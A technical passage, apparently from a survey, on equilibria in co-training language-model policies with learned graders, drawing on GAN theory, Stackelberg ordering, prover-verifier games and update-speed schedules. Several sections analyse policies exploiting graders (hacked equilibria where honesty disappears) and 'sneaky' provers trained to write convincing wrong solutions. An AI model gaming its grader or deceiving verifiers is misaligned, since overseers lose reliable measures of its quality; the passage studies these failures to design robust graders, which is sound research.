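In the Wasserstein example, the generator's shift pays only if the discriminator stands still. Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker kind of stability, the proximal equilibrium, which takes some of the discriminator's response into account. They replace the value V(G, D) with

V_prox(G, D) = max over D′ of [V(G, D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D‖²].

Here D is the current discriminator, D′ is the one it adapts into, and λ sets the penalty for adapting. A proximal equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium of the game with this new value. At λ = 0 the discriminator adapts without penalty, and the equilibria are the Stackelberg solutions with the generator as leader. As λ grows without limit, the discriminator stops adapting and the definition becomes that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Any pair that is stable at a high λ is also stable at every lower λ.

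They proved that second-order Wasserstein GANs have such an equilibrium at the generator closest to the data if the set of optimal discriminators is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. They measured the distance between two discriminators as the average squared difference between their slopes on real data.

For the same normal distributions, with a transport cost of half the squared distance, the best generator is again w = 1 and u = 0, with a value of 0.5. Against a fixed discriminator, a shift of 3 lowers the value to −4. If the discriminator can respond freely, the same shift raises the value to 5. At λ = 1 the discriminator responds only partly, but the value is still at least 2, so the generator no longer benefits from the shift.

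The result for ordinary Wasserstein GANs needs stronger assumptions, which the example with |x| doesn't meet. One of them is that every point moves by at least some minimum distance when the data is turned into the generator's distribution, and in this example the point at zero doesn't move. A direct calculation shows that a small enough shift is still an improvement at any positive λ.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained image GANs on the proximal value. The Inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, rose in all four set-ups they compared on the CIFAR-10 dataset. The smallest gain was from 4.16 to 4.56 and the largest from 2.52 to 4.23. Each proximal update included 20 optimisation steps for the discriminator, compared with five in standard training, so the extra discriminator training may explain part of the gains.

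### Randomising over networks

A game without a pure equilibrium may still have a mixed one. In *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), Barnett explains the most general existence result, which Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952. A game has a mixed Nash equilibrium if each player's set of choices is compact and the payoffs change continuously with the choices. For neural networks, compactness means that the weights stay within fixed limits. The proof approximates the game with finite games on finer and finer grids, applies Nash's theorem to each, and takes the limit.

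Glicksberg's theorem doesn't require a zero-sum game, so it also covers a policy and a grader fitted to quality labels, as long as both networks have bounded weights and their losses are finite and continuous. But the equilibrium may involve a very large number of networks. As Barnett stresses, a mixed strategy in a GAN is a probability distribution over the generator's *weights*. Each setting of the weights already defines a distribution over images, so a mixed strategy is a distribution over distributions.

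*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that a mixture of roughly p/ε² generators, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, is enough for an approximate equilibrium against discriminators with p parameters. In this equilibrium, neither side can gain more than ε by changing strategy. The result assumes that a single generator can concentrate its output near any chosen point, and that the payoffs are bounded and change smoothly. It holds because a discriminator of limited size can apply only a limited range of tests, and a large enough sample of generators passes nearly all of them.

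With a million-parameter discriminator and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 100 million generators, which is far too many to train. Arora and colleagues showed how to combine the mixture into one larger generator, which uses part of its random input to select a component. This generator needs on the order of p² parameters, but it turns the mixed equilibrium into an approximate *pure* one.

The experiments used a mixture of five generators and five discriminators. On CIFAR-10, the mixture raised the Inception score of a standard image GAN from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN with about five times as many parameters reached only 7.34 with the best of 27 combinations of settings, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the gain. Some components tended to drop out of the mixture during training, so the experiments also used a penalty to keep the weights from becoming too uneven.

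*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) gives a shorter proof that an equilibrium exists. Computers store weights with finite precision, so a GAN of fixed size has a finite, though enormous, number of possible networks, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The paper calls these finite games GANGs, for Generative Adversarial Network Games. In a zero-sum GANG, every local equilibrium in mixed strategies is also a global one, because a player who could do better with another network can gain by using it slightly more often. This is a small change to the mixture even if the network's weights are completely different from those already in use.

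Finding that better network is the hard part, so Oliehoek and colleagues define a *resource-bounded* equilibrium, in which neither player's available training method can find an improvement. Their algorithm keeps a growing collection of generators and discriminators and solves for the equilibrium mixture of the current collection. It then trains a new network against each side's mixture, and stops when the new networks don't do better. For language models, each new policy could require a whole reinforcement learning run, and trust in the resulting equilibrium would depend on how thoroughly those runs searched for improvements.

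Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. Arora and colleagues constructed a small game in which the generator can reproduce the data and a pure equilibrium exists, but the players never settled when they took turns making their best responses.

### What changes for language models

A language model can randomise over answers without randomising over weights. For a prompt x, its expected reward is

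the sum over answers y of π(y | x) × r(x, y),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and r is the grader's score. The sum is linear in the policy's probabilities. If one policy earns 0.4 and another 0.8, a policy that imitates each of them half the time earns 0.6. The sum is also linear in the scores, so averaging two graders' scores averages the rewards they would give.

*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) analyzes GANs using the same distinction. The payoff is a complicated function of the weights but a simple function of the distributions and scores that the weights represent. The classical minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium if the payoff has this simple form and each player's options form a compact, convex set.

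For a language model, the theorem implies that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium with one policy and one grader if three conditions hold. The number of possible answers must be finite, which a length limit ensures. The policy must be able to produce any probability distribution over those answers. The grader's possible score functions must form a compact, convex set, such as all functions with scores between 0 and 1, or all weighted sums of fixed features with limits on the weights. This is an inference from a general theorem, not a result from experiments on language models.

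The inference still holds with a KL penalty. The penalty gives the policy's objective the curvature the theorem requires, and the game still counts as zero-sum because the penalty depends only on the policy. *GANGs* (Oliehoek, van der Pol and colleagues, 2017), the forerunner of the 2018 paper, likewise treats GAN games as zero-sum when their losses include terms that depend on only one player.

Real networks break the second and third conditions. The average of two graders' scores may not be a function that any single network of the same size can compute, and a fixed-size policy may not be able to imitate each of two others half the time. Gidel and colleagues describe the set of functions that networks can represent as "almost convex", since a wider network can hold several smaller ones and average their outputs. They use this to prove that a single pair of networks can reach an approximate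 equilibrium against smaller opponents, meaning that neither network loses more than about ε to any opponent below a certain size.

That size grows only as ε times the square root of the number of parameters, ignoring constants and a logarithm. For networks with a billion parameters and ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers only opponents with up to about 3,000 parameters. The proof also assumes a particular kind of generator with one-dimensional random input, and a language model isn't that kind of generator.

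Gidel and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging, though the game is tiny. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide equal armies among several battlefields, and each tries to win as many as possible. Any fixed division loses to some other one, so a good player has to be unpredictable. Gidel and colleagues trained one small network per side to turn random noise into divisions among three battlefields. On average over 40 training runs, a best-responding opponent could win less against the networks as training went on. A single network can therefore learn a useful mixed strategy without a collection of separate networks.

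### Two exploits and a grader that catches one

Letting the policy randomise doesn't guarantee a stable pair if the grader's options are too limited. Suppose a policy has two exploits, A and B. Each scores 0 if the grader catches it and 1 otherwise, while an honest answer always scores 0.6. The grader minimises the policy's score, but it can catch only one exploit at a time.

| | Grader catches A | Grader catches B |
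|---|---|---|
| **Policy uses A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Policy uses B** | 1 | 0 |
| **Policy answers honestly** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the grader catches A, the policy does best by always using B, and the grader then does better by catching B. The same holds with A and B swapped, so no single grader is part of an equilibrium, even though the policy can choose any mixture of the three answers. A KL penalty makes the policy's response less extreme but doesn't create an equilibrium. If the two exploits are equally likely under the reference policy, the policy still uses the uncaught one more, so the grader still gains by switching.

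Now suppose the grader flips a fair coin to choose which exploit to catch. Each exploit earns 0.5 on average and honesty earns 0.6, so the policy does best by always answering honestly. The grader can't lower an honest policy's score by changing the odds, so this is an equilibrium. Honesty remains optimal with uneven odds as long as the grader catches each exploit at least 40% of the time.

If the honest score drops to 0.4, the same grader produces a hacked equilibrium. Both exploits still earn 0.5, so the policy splits its answers between them and never answers honestly. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy, and the run would look stable. On tasks scored as right or wrong, the honest score is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, so hard problems are more likely than easy ones to have hacked equilibria.

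More exploits make honesty harder to sustain. If the policy has n equally good exploits and the grader can catch k at a time, spreading its coverage evenly across them, each exploit earns 1 − k/n on average. With ten exploits and a grader that catches one at a time, the honest score has to be at least 0.9 to sustain honesty. If the honest score is 0.6, the grader has to catch at least four of the ten at a time.

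A KL penalty can improve the outcome if the reference model rarely uses the exploits. Suppose the honest score is 0.4, the grader covers both exploits evenly, and the reference model answers honestly 98% of the time. The policy then exploits the grader in about 5% of its answers at β = 0.1 and about 75% at β = 0.02. Both outcomes are equilibria of their respective games, so we can infer little about the quality of the policy from the existence of an equilibrium.

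### Using several graders

A developer can approximate a randomising grader with an ensemble, a group of graders trained to catch different things. It can, for example, draw one at random for each batch. The policy must not be able to predict the draw. If the grader catches A for a hundred steps and then B for a hundred steps, the policy has time to adapt to each change.

Averaging the graders' scores is usually better than drawing one grader at random, because it gives every answer the same expected score with less noise. GRPO makes the difference larger because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group with one answer of each kind, where the honest answer scores 0.6, the honest answer's advantage under either grader alone is only 0.16, while the uncaught exploit gets 1.14 and the caught one gets −1.30. If the developer averages the scores first, the honest answer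 gets 1.41 and each exploit gets −0.71. Both methods favour the honest answer on average, but averaging the scores makes its advantage almost nine times as large.

Taking the *lowest* score in the ensemble protects better. Each exploit then scores 0 because one of the two graders always catches it, so honesty is optimal even at 0.4. The ensemble acts like a single grader that catches both exploits. The drawback is that a good answer also gets a low score if any one grader misjudges it. Neither method helps with an exploit that every grader misses, which is a real risk when the graders learned from the same data.

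### Existence theorems for games with a KL penalty

Recent existence theorems for language models have much cleaner assumptions than those for GANs, but they concern games between two policies in which a fixed model judges the answers.

In Nash learning from human feedback, two policies answer the same prompt at the same time, and a fixed preference function gives the probability that one answer beats the other. The game has a unique equilibrium when both policies have a KL penalty. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) let the policies move in turn. A Leader writes an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to write one that people would prefer. Pásztor and colleagues proved that a unique Stackelberg equilibrium exists if both policies have a positive KL penalty and the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

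Without the penalties, the sequential game still has an equilibrium, and in at least one of its equilibria neither player randomises. The Follower in this game sees the Leader's actual answer, whereas in the usual Stackelberg game it knows only the Leader's probabilities. Suppose people's preferences form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the players move simultaneously, choosing each answer a third of the time guarantees a player a win rate of 1/2. If the Follower sees the Leader's answer first, it can always pick the one that beats it, so the Leader wins a third of the time whatever it does and gains nothing by randomising.

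*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses a similar game to find a grader's mistakes. Given an ensemble of trained preference models, the Follower looks for an answer that makes the models disagree about how it compares with the Leader's, while the Leader looks for answers that make such disagreement hard to produce. Comparisons with high disagreement become candidates for human labelling. With a synthetic judge in place of people, the trained policies produced more comparisons in which the models disagreed strongly and their average prediction was wrong.

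Their theorem covers any fixed payoff u(x, y, y′) for a prompt x, the Leader's answer y and the Follower's answer y′, as long as there are finitely many prompts and answers. An equilibrium always exists, and if both KL penalties are positive, it is unique and has an explicit formula. The Follower reweights its reference probabilities just as a KL-penalised policy does against a fixed grader, with u as the score and the size of its own penalty, τ, in place of β. The Leader shifts its reference probabilities toward answers that leave the Follower with less to gain.

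None of these three results applies to a grader that learns during the run. They all assume a fixed preference model and let both players choose any probability distribution over answers, and these distributions form a convex set. In co-training, the grader is limited to the score functions its network can produce, which generally don't form a convex set.

The derivation behind Formenti and colleagues' formula extends to one simple kind of changing grader, although they don't discuss it. In this version, the Follower chooses from a finite panel of frozen graders instead of from answers, and tries to minimise the Leader's score. With a small τ, it nearly always picks the harshest grader for each answer, so the policy's reward is a softened version of the panel's lowest score. In the game with two exploits, an even reference and τ = 0.1 give each exploit a score of about 0.07, so honesty wins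 easily with a score of 0.4. The equilibrium exists and is unique, but only the choice of grader adapts. The theorem no longer applies once the developer updates the graders' weights.

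## Decide which player commits first, and set the update speeds to match

A co-training run without a pure Nash equilibrium can still have a stable outcome in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. That outcome may depend on which player commits first. The order depends largely on how fast each player learns relative to the other, so developers influence it whenever they set learning rates and update schedules, even if they don't intend to.

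### When the order changes the outcome

Suppose one player chooses x to minimize f(x, y), and the other chooses y to maximize it. If the x player commits first, the result is the minimax value, the minimum over x of the maximum over y. If the y player commits first, the result is the maximin value, the maximum over y of the minimum over x. The two values are equal if f is convex in x and concave in y and each player's options form a compact, convex set. When the players are neural networks, the loss is rarely convex in one player's weights and concave in the other's.

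Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give a simple example of a game whose value depends on who commits first. The x player minimizes f(x, y) = sin(x + y) and the y player maximizes it. Whoever moves second controls the sum, so the value is 1 if the x player commits first and −1 if the y player does. The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, not even a local one, because wherever both gradients are zero, the sine is 1 or −1 and one of the players can gain by moving slightly.

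Which player commits first can also determine whether a policy hacks its grader. In the earlier game with two exploits, the grader can catch only one at a time. An uncaught exploit scores 1, and an honest answer scores 0.6.

| Order | Policy's choice | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy commits first | Honest answers | 0.6 |
| Grader commits first to catching one exploit | The other exploit | 1 |
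| Grader commits first to a fair coin flip | Honest answers | 0.6 |

A policy that commits first can't rely on a single exploit, because the grader would then catch it. Splitting its answers between the two exploits would earn only 0.5, so answering honestly is better. The order doesn't matter if the grader can randomise.

### Local minimax points

Gradient training only explores small changes, so Jin and colleagues define a local version of the Stackelberg equilibrium. With x as the leader's choice and y as the follower's, a pair (x\*, y\*) is a *local minimax point* if

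f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y′ of f(x, y′)

for all x and y within a small distance δ of x\* and y\*. Here y′ ranges over the points within a distance h(δ) of y\*, where h is some function that shrinks to zero as δ does. The condition must hold for every sufficiently small δ.

The left inequality means the follower can't gain by a small change. The right one means the leader can't gain by a small change once the follower makes a small adjustment in response. A local Nash equilibrium is stricter because it requires that the leader can't gain by a small change even if the follower doesn't respond. Every local Nash equilibrium is therefore a local minimax point, but not the other way round.

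Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² at the point (0, 0). If the follower stays at y = 0, f equals −x², and the leader can lower it by moving in either direction. But the follower's best response to x is y = 2.5x, which turns f into 5.25x², so any move makes the leader worse off. Therefore (0, 0) is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium.

A global Stackelberg solution always exists if f is continuous and both players' sets of options are compact. A local minimax point may not exist, and gradient training may not stay at the global solution. In the earlier game with flattery and padding, for example, the policy's best commitment is to use each trick half the time, but if the grader currently penalises only flattery, the policy's gradient pushes it away from that mix and toward padding.

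### Policies that lead and graders that lead

The GAN objective makes the generator the leader, which suits developers who keep the generator and discard the discriminator.

Work on language models uses both orders. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), lists three papers on iterative RLHF that treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower, by Makar-Limanov and colleagues, Ji and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues. That order suits a run that refits the reward model to answers from the latest policy. Wang and colleagues instead put the reward model first, as Garrido-Merchán does. They ask which reward a designer should choose when the policy will maximise it subject to a KL penalty.

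The best reward for the designer to choose is often not the user's true utility. In the paper's example, a base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If β = 1 and the designer uses those values as the reward, the trained policy gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, for an average utility of 1.23. If the designer assigns rewards of 0 and 3, the share of neutral answers rises to 69% and the utility to 1.69.

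Wang and colleagues proved that if rewards must lie between 0 and some limit B, the best reward function gives B to every answer whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold for each prompt is the average utility that the resulting policy achieves. The limit matters because larger rewards push the policy further from the base model and can encourage reward hacking.

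A grader that leads in this way exaggerates the differences between answers by design. The neutral answer in the example is worth one more point to the user but earns three more points of reward. Such scores can be good for training a policy but poor for measuring the quality of its answers. The result also assumes that the designer already knows the user's utility, so it applies to choosing a reward, not to a grader that is still learning what good answers look like.

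### Prover-verifier games

The clearest theoretical case for having the grader commit first comes from prover-verifier games. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study a verifier that must answer a yes-or-no question with help from a more capable prover. The verifier's loss is low when it answers correctly, while the prover's is low when the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no.

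The goal is a verifier that is *complete*, meaning some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and *sound*, meaning no prover can convince it when the answer is no. Anil and colleagues worked out which orders of play lead to such verifiers, including whether the players see the question before or after choosing their strategies.

| Order | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question | Exactly the complete and sound protocols |
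| Both commit at once, before seeing the question | Include the complete and sound protocols, but also ones in which the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question appears | The prover's messages carry no information |
| Verifier commits after seeing the question | The verifier outputs the known answer without learning to check proofs |

In the last case, the verifier can always give the same answer. A similar failure could occur in training if a verifier saw the same few questions often enough to memorise their answers.

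A prover that commits first does best by hiding what it knows, because its loss penalises confident rejections. Suppose half the questions have the answer yes, and the verifier can't tell which without help. If the prover's messages reveal the answer, the verifier might give yes a probability of 99% on the yes questions and 1% on the others. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which averages 2.31. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best response is to give yes a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's loss is 0.69.

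This depends on taking the logarithm of the verifier's probability. In reinforcement learning, the reward is often the probability itself. Hiding information and providing it then both earn the prover 0.5 on average, so the reward favors neither.

The result is different when the verifier leads. A verifier that accepts only valid proofs has zero loss, because the prover's best response is to supply a valid proof whenever one exists. If the verifier accepts some false proof, the prover's best response includes it, which raises the verifier's loss. The verifier therefore does best by committing to a complete and sound rule. This argument assumes that the verifier can represent such a rule and that the prover finds its best response to any rule the verifier chooses.

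Anil and colleagues tested the idea on two small tasks. In one, the verifier had to find the colour of a plus sign but could see only part of the picture, so the prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and trained the prover further to make it answer wrongly. The verifier never wrongly answered yes. In the same test, a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had zero precision because it had learned to rely on the prover's messages.

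### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues proved that a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier leading exists exactly when the verifier can be complete and sound, where completeness here also requires the helpful prover's solutions to be correct.

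The theorem assumes that the provers can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. Language models are random and can represent only some of these functions, and Kirchner and colleagues say their experiments don't match the assumption exactly. They also have no guarantee that training will find the equilibrium. In each round, they trained a verifier on solutions from the provers of earlier rounds and then trained the provers against the new verifier. The verifier therefore learned from past attacks instead of anticipating the next one, as a true leader would.

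The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. People working under time limits became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The procedure therefore produces a model that writes convincing wrong solutions, and a developer would have to keep that model out of use.

Training for checkable solutions also lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues' provers reached about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A "solver" learns to answer correctly and then stays fixed, and a "translator" rewrites its solutions in a form the verifier can check. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for wrong answers.

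They proved that the equilibria with the verifier leading are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound. The proof assumes that some verifier classifies every solution correctly. The leader can then achieve zero loss, so its loss is zero at every equilibrium. If the best available verifier makes mistakes, leading still minimises its loss against a prover that exploits them but no longer guarantees soundness.

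On a set of mathematics problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A single prover trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues describe scored only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

### Which player should lead

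These results suggest that the player whose quality the developer needs to guarantee should commit first. If the product is a generator, it should do well against the best discriminator, and if it is a verifier that will later face unfamiliar provers, it should do well against the best prover.

The rule fails for the prover that hides information. Putting this prover first makes its proofs useless, even if the developer wants to guarantee their quality, because its objective measures persuasion. A leader optimises its own objective, taking the other player's response into account, so leading guarantees quality only if that objective measures quality once the other player has responded. A GAN's generator meets this condition, since its loss against the best discriminator measures how far its samples are from the real data. A policy whose grader is refitted to reliable quality labels also meets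 it, since its score from an accurate grader is its true quality.

Letting the policy lead also can't make up for a grader's lack of capacity. In the game with two exploits, it keeps the policy from using either one, but the grader can still catch only one. This outcome may be acceptable to a developer who only needs a good policy, but not to one who plans to reuse the grader, because the next policy may use the exploit that the grader misses.

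### Turn the order into update speeds

A developer can make one player the follower by letting it learn faster. If the grader adapts almost completely after each small change in the policy, the policy in effect commits first.

In a zero-sum game, once the follower is at its best response, the leader can use its ordinary gradient and ignore small changes in the follower's weights, because they have almost no effect on the payoff. Jin and colleagues studied *gradient descent-ascent*, in which each player follows its own gradient, with the follower's learning rate set to γ times the leader's. As γ grows without limit, the points where training can stably settle become exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. For any fixed γ, there are games in which a local minimax point is unstable and games in which training settles at points that are optimal under neither order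 of commitment.

GAN developers used different speeds before this theory existed. In 2017, Heusel and colleagues proposed the "two time-scale update rule", which gives the generator and discriminator separate learning rates. They gave a convergence result for the rule, but Jin and colleagues point out that the result depends on strong assumptions.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, showed that the ratio doesn't need to be infinite. Every strict local minimax point has some finite ratio above which it is stable. A settling point that is not a local minimax point likewise becomes unstable above some finite ratio. In one of their examples, the part of the game that can become unstable reduces to

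f(a, c) = −a²/2 − ac − c²/4,

where the leader chooses a and the follower chooses c. The follower's best response is c = −2a, which gives the leader a²/2, so the leader does best at zero. The table shows what happens near that point over 100 updates when the leader's learning rate is 0.01.

| Follower's rate ÷ leader's rate | Swings around the equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | Grow by about 28% |
| 2 | Stay about the same size |
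| 4 | Shrink by about 39% |

When the follower updates at the same speed as the leader, it responds too slowly, and the leader keeps gaining by moving away. When the follower updates more than twice as fast, it responds soon enough to remove that gain. In the example with −x² + 5xy − y², the follower only has to update faster than the leader.

A strict local Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is stable at any ratio if the steps are small enough. The ratio therefore matters most when a run's only stable outcomes depend on the follower's response. The threshold depends on the second derivatives of the loss at the equilibrium, which a developer can't know before training a language model. A very high ratio also slows the leader, because the follower's steps can't grow indefinitely.

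These theorems cover zero-sum games. In a general-sum game, a small change to the follower's best response has no first-order effect on the follower's payoff, but it usually has one on the leader's. Update speeds alone therefore don't give a player the leader's incentives, and the leader's gradient must also include the steering term.

Anil and colleagues' experiments fit this distinction. Training worked in the simpler of their two tasks even though they updated the verifier five times for every prover update, which would seem to make the prover the leader and so encourage it to hide information. It probably worked because the prover followed its ordinary gradient, which leaves out the effect of its messages on what the verifier learns. Anil and colleagues were looking for a Nash equilibrium because the gradients for a Stackelberg equilibrium take a lot of computation. Every equilibrium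 with the verifier leading is also a Nash equilibrium of their game, so they could train for a Nash equilibrium and then test the frozen verifier.

To make the grader the leader, a developer would reverse the speeds and train the policy almost to its best response before each small update of the grader. The policy will then exploit every flaw it can find in each version of the grader. This helps build a robust grader, but the intermediate policies aren't fit for use.

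### Limiting the discriminator's lead

In theory, the grader should update quickly when the policy commits first. But two recent runs with discriminators include rules that stop the grader from learning when it gets too far ahead of the policy.

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without seeing the notes to come (*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*). Learned models supplied the main reward by scoring how well the chords fit the melody. A policy trained on that reward alone tended to repeat a few safe chords. Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learned to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in a dataset, and gave the policy an extra reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a sequence came from the dataset.

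For the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator once every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only if the extra reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, was above 1.0. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to D of about 0.63, so the discriminator stayed frozen until it rated the policy's chords as more likely real than fake. They updated it during only 67 of the 1,000 policy updates.

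That makes the discriminator look like the slower player, but its peak learning rate was 180 times the policy's. The number of updates multiplied by the peak learning rate is about 12 times as large for the discriminator as for the policy. This measure is crude, but it shows that the number of updates alone doesn't determine which player is faster.

The table compares the full method with the same training without the discriminator. Harmony is the share of melody notes that belong to the chord being played, and the diversity score roughly counts the distinct patterns in the output.

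| | Harmony, test melodies | Diversity, test melodies | Harmony, unfamiliar dataset | Diversity, unfamiliar dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| With discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human-written chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The diversity gain held across three random seeds, and also when Wu and colleagues replaced PPO with a version of GRPO.

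Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems: the new model, an earlier one trained by reinforcement learning, and one trained only to imitate the dataset. The new model had the highest average rating on all three questions. Its lead over the earlier reinforcement learning model was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and sense of control. The study doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the new model also had more training data and an added reward for randomness. The ablations don't test the update schedule, so the evidence supports using the discriminator more than it supports the rule for pacing its updates.

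*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for language models. Its method, VARL, multiplies a correctness reward by the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the answer. In the paper's tests, VARL kept most of the gains in accuracy while making outputs more human-like. It trains only the discriminator for the first 20 steps, then updates the discriminator only when its accuracy on the newest batch is below 80%. The discriminator's training data also includes older outputs.

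If the distributions of human and model answers overlap by 40%, the best possible discriminator is 80% accurate on equal numbers of each. The rule therefore lets the discriminator learn from fairly large differences but stops it from reaching its best possible accuracy while the policy's answers are still easy to tell from human ones.

### Why an overly strong discriminator stops helping

The theory assumes the leader has an exact gradient. A language-model policy gets only scores for the answers it sampled, so it can learn only if those scores differ in a useful way. Suppose a discriminator recognises all the policy's answers and gives them probabilities between 0.001 and 0.003. Standard GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, but Damani and colleagues don't, so these differences produce almost no update. Dividing would restore the size of the update but also magnify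 any noise in the scores.

The damage depends on how the developer combines the rewards. In VARL, a correct answer with a discriminator score of 0.002 earns 0.002, while a wrong answer earns 0, so an overly strong discriminator also nearly erases the reward for correctness. The music run adds the rewards together, so only the discriminator's contribution shrinks toward zero, and the policy is left with the reward it was already hacking.

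Giving the discriminator's reward more weight isn't a good substitute for keeping it informative. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight, harmony on the test melodies fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and diversity didn't improve. Showing the discriminator the melody as well as the chords reduced diversity to 23.5. They suspect that the extra information helped the discriminator memorise the training examples.

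A grader that learns too slowly causes the opposite problem, because the policy has time to exploit the grader's mistakes. The frozen grader in the Cooper experiments is the extreme case. Rules that freeze a discriminator also carry some of this risk. While the discriminator is frozen, the policy can raise its score without making its output more realistic, and the discriminator starts learning again only after the policy has improved against it.

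### Pacing graders fitted to quality

Limiting the grader's accuracy is less necessary when the grader learns from quality labels. An accurate grader of this kind separates good answers from bad ones, so the policy can still learn from its scores which of its own answers to favour. Cooper updated such a grader at every training step without an accuracy threshold, and its policies kept improving.

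*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested how long to train a model on one task before switching to the other. One language model with 8 billion parameters both answers questions and writes a rubric for each question. A smaller, frozen model uses the rubric to score the answers. Training alternates between K steps on answering and K steps on writing rubrics. A rubric earns more reward when it produces a larger gap between the scores of a preferred answer and a rejected one.

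Changing K only affects how far each role adapts before the other starts to respond; the ratio of updates stays at one to one. The table shows the policy's average score on 12 benchmarks.

| Steps per turn (K) | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.9% |
| 10 | 68.5% |
| 20 | 68.6% |
| 50 | 69.3% |
| 100 | 68.7% |

Changing K fiftyfold moved the average by at most 1.4 points, and Li and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to this choice. The small advantage at 50 may not be meaningful, since changing the size of the frozen judge moved the score up and down by more, with no clear pattern.

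When Li and colleagues trained the rubric writer first and then froze it, the resulting policies scored 68.0% or 68.3%, depending on how the preference pairs were built. Co-training therefore raised the score by about one point. A policy trained with a frozen conventional reward model scored only 59.7%, but freezing can't explain most of that gap, because policies trained with frozen rubric writers scored nearly as high as the one trained with the co-trained writer.

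The preference labels are a weak point in this design. In the best version, Li and colleagues pair a current answer with one from an earlier stage of training and label the newer answer as better. If the policy starts hacking the rubrics, its newer answers will contain more of the exploit, and the labels will then train the rubric writer to reward it. No choice of K fixes this, so a developer would need some labels that don't depend on when the policy wrote the answer.

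## Detect cycling and damp it

Training can fail to reach a stable outcome even when one exists. In cycling, the policy adopts a behaviour that the grader rewards, the grader learns to penalise it, the policy switches to another behaviour, and eventually the grader rewards the first one again. Gradient training cycles even in games where each player controls a single number, and in those games simple algebra shows what causes the cycling and what stops it.

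### The smallest game that cycles

Let one player choose x to minimise f(x, y) = xy while the other chooses y to maximise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1 and both players moving at once, the updates are

new x = x − 0.1y and new y = y + 0.1x.

From (1, 0) the players go to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Squaring and adding the two updates shows that x² + y² grows by exactly 1% per update, so the distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5%. The players circle the equilibrium once every 63 updates, and after 1,000 updates they are about 145 times as far from it as when they started. A smaller step slows this spiral but doesn't stop it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that simultaneous updates diverge on games of this kind at any step size.

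GAN developers usually update the players in turn. If the y player responds to the new x instead of the old one, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy never changes, so the players keep moving around the equilibrium on a slightly squashed circle without converging or spiraling outward.

A penalty of (c/2)x² on the x player can stand in for the KL penalty on a policy. With simultaneous updates, the squared growth factor becomes 1.01 − 0.1c, which falls below 1 once c exceeds the step size of 0.1. With alternating updates it is 1 − 0.1c, so any positive penalty damps the motion. The table shows roughly how the distance changes over 1,000 updates.

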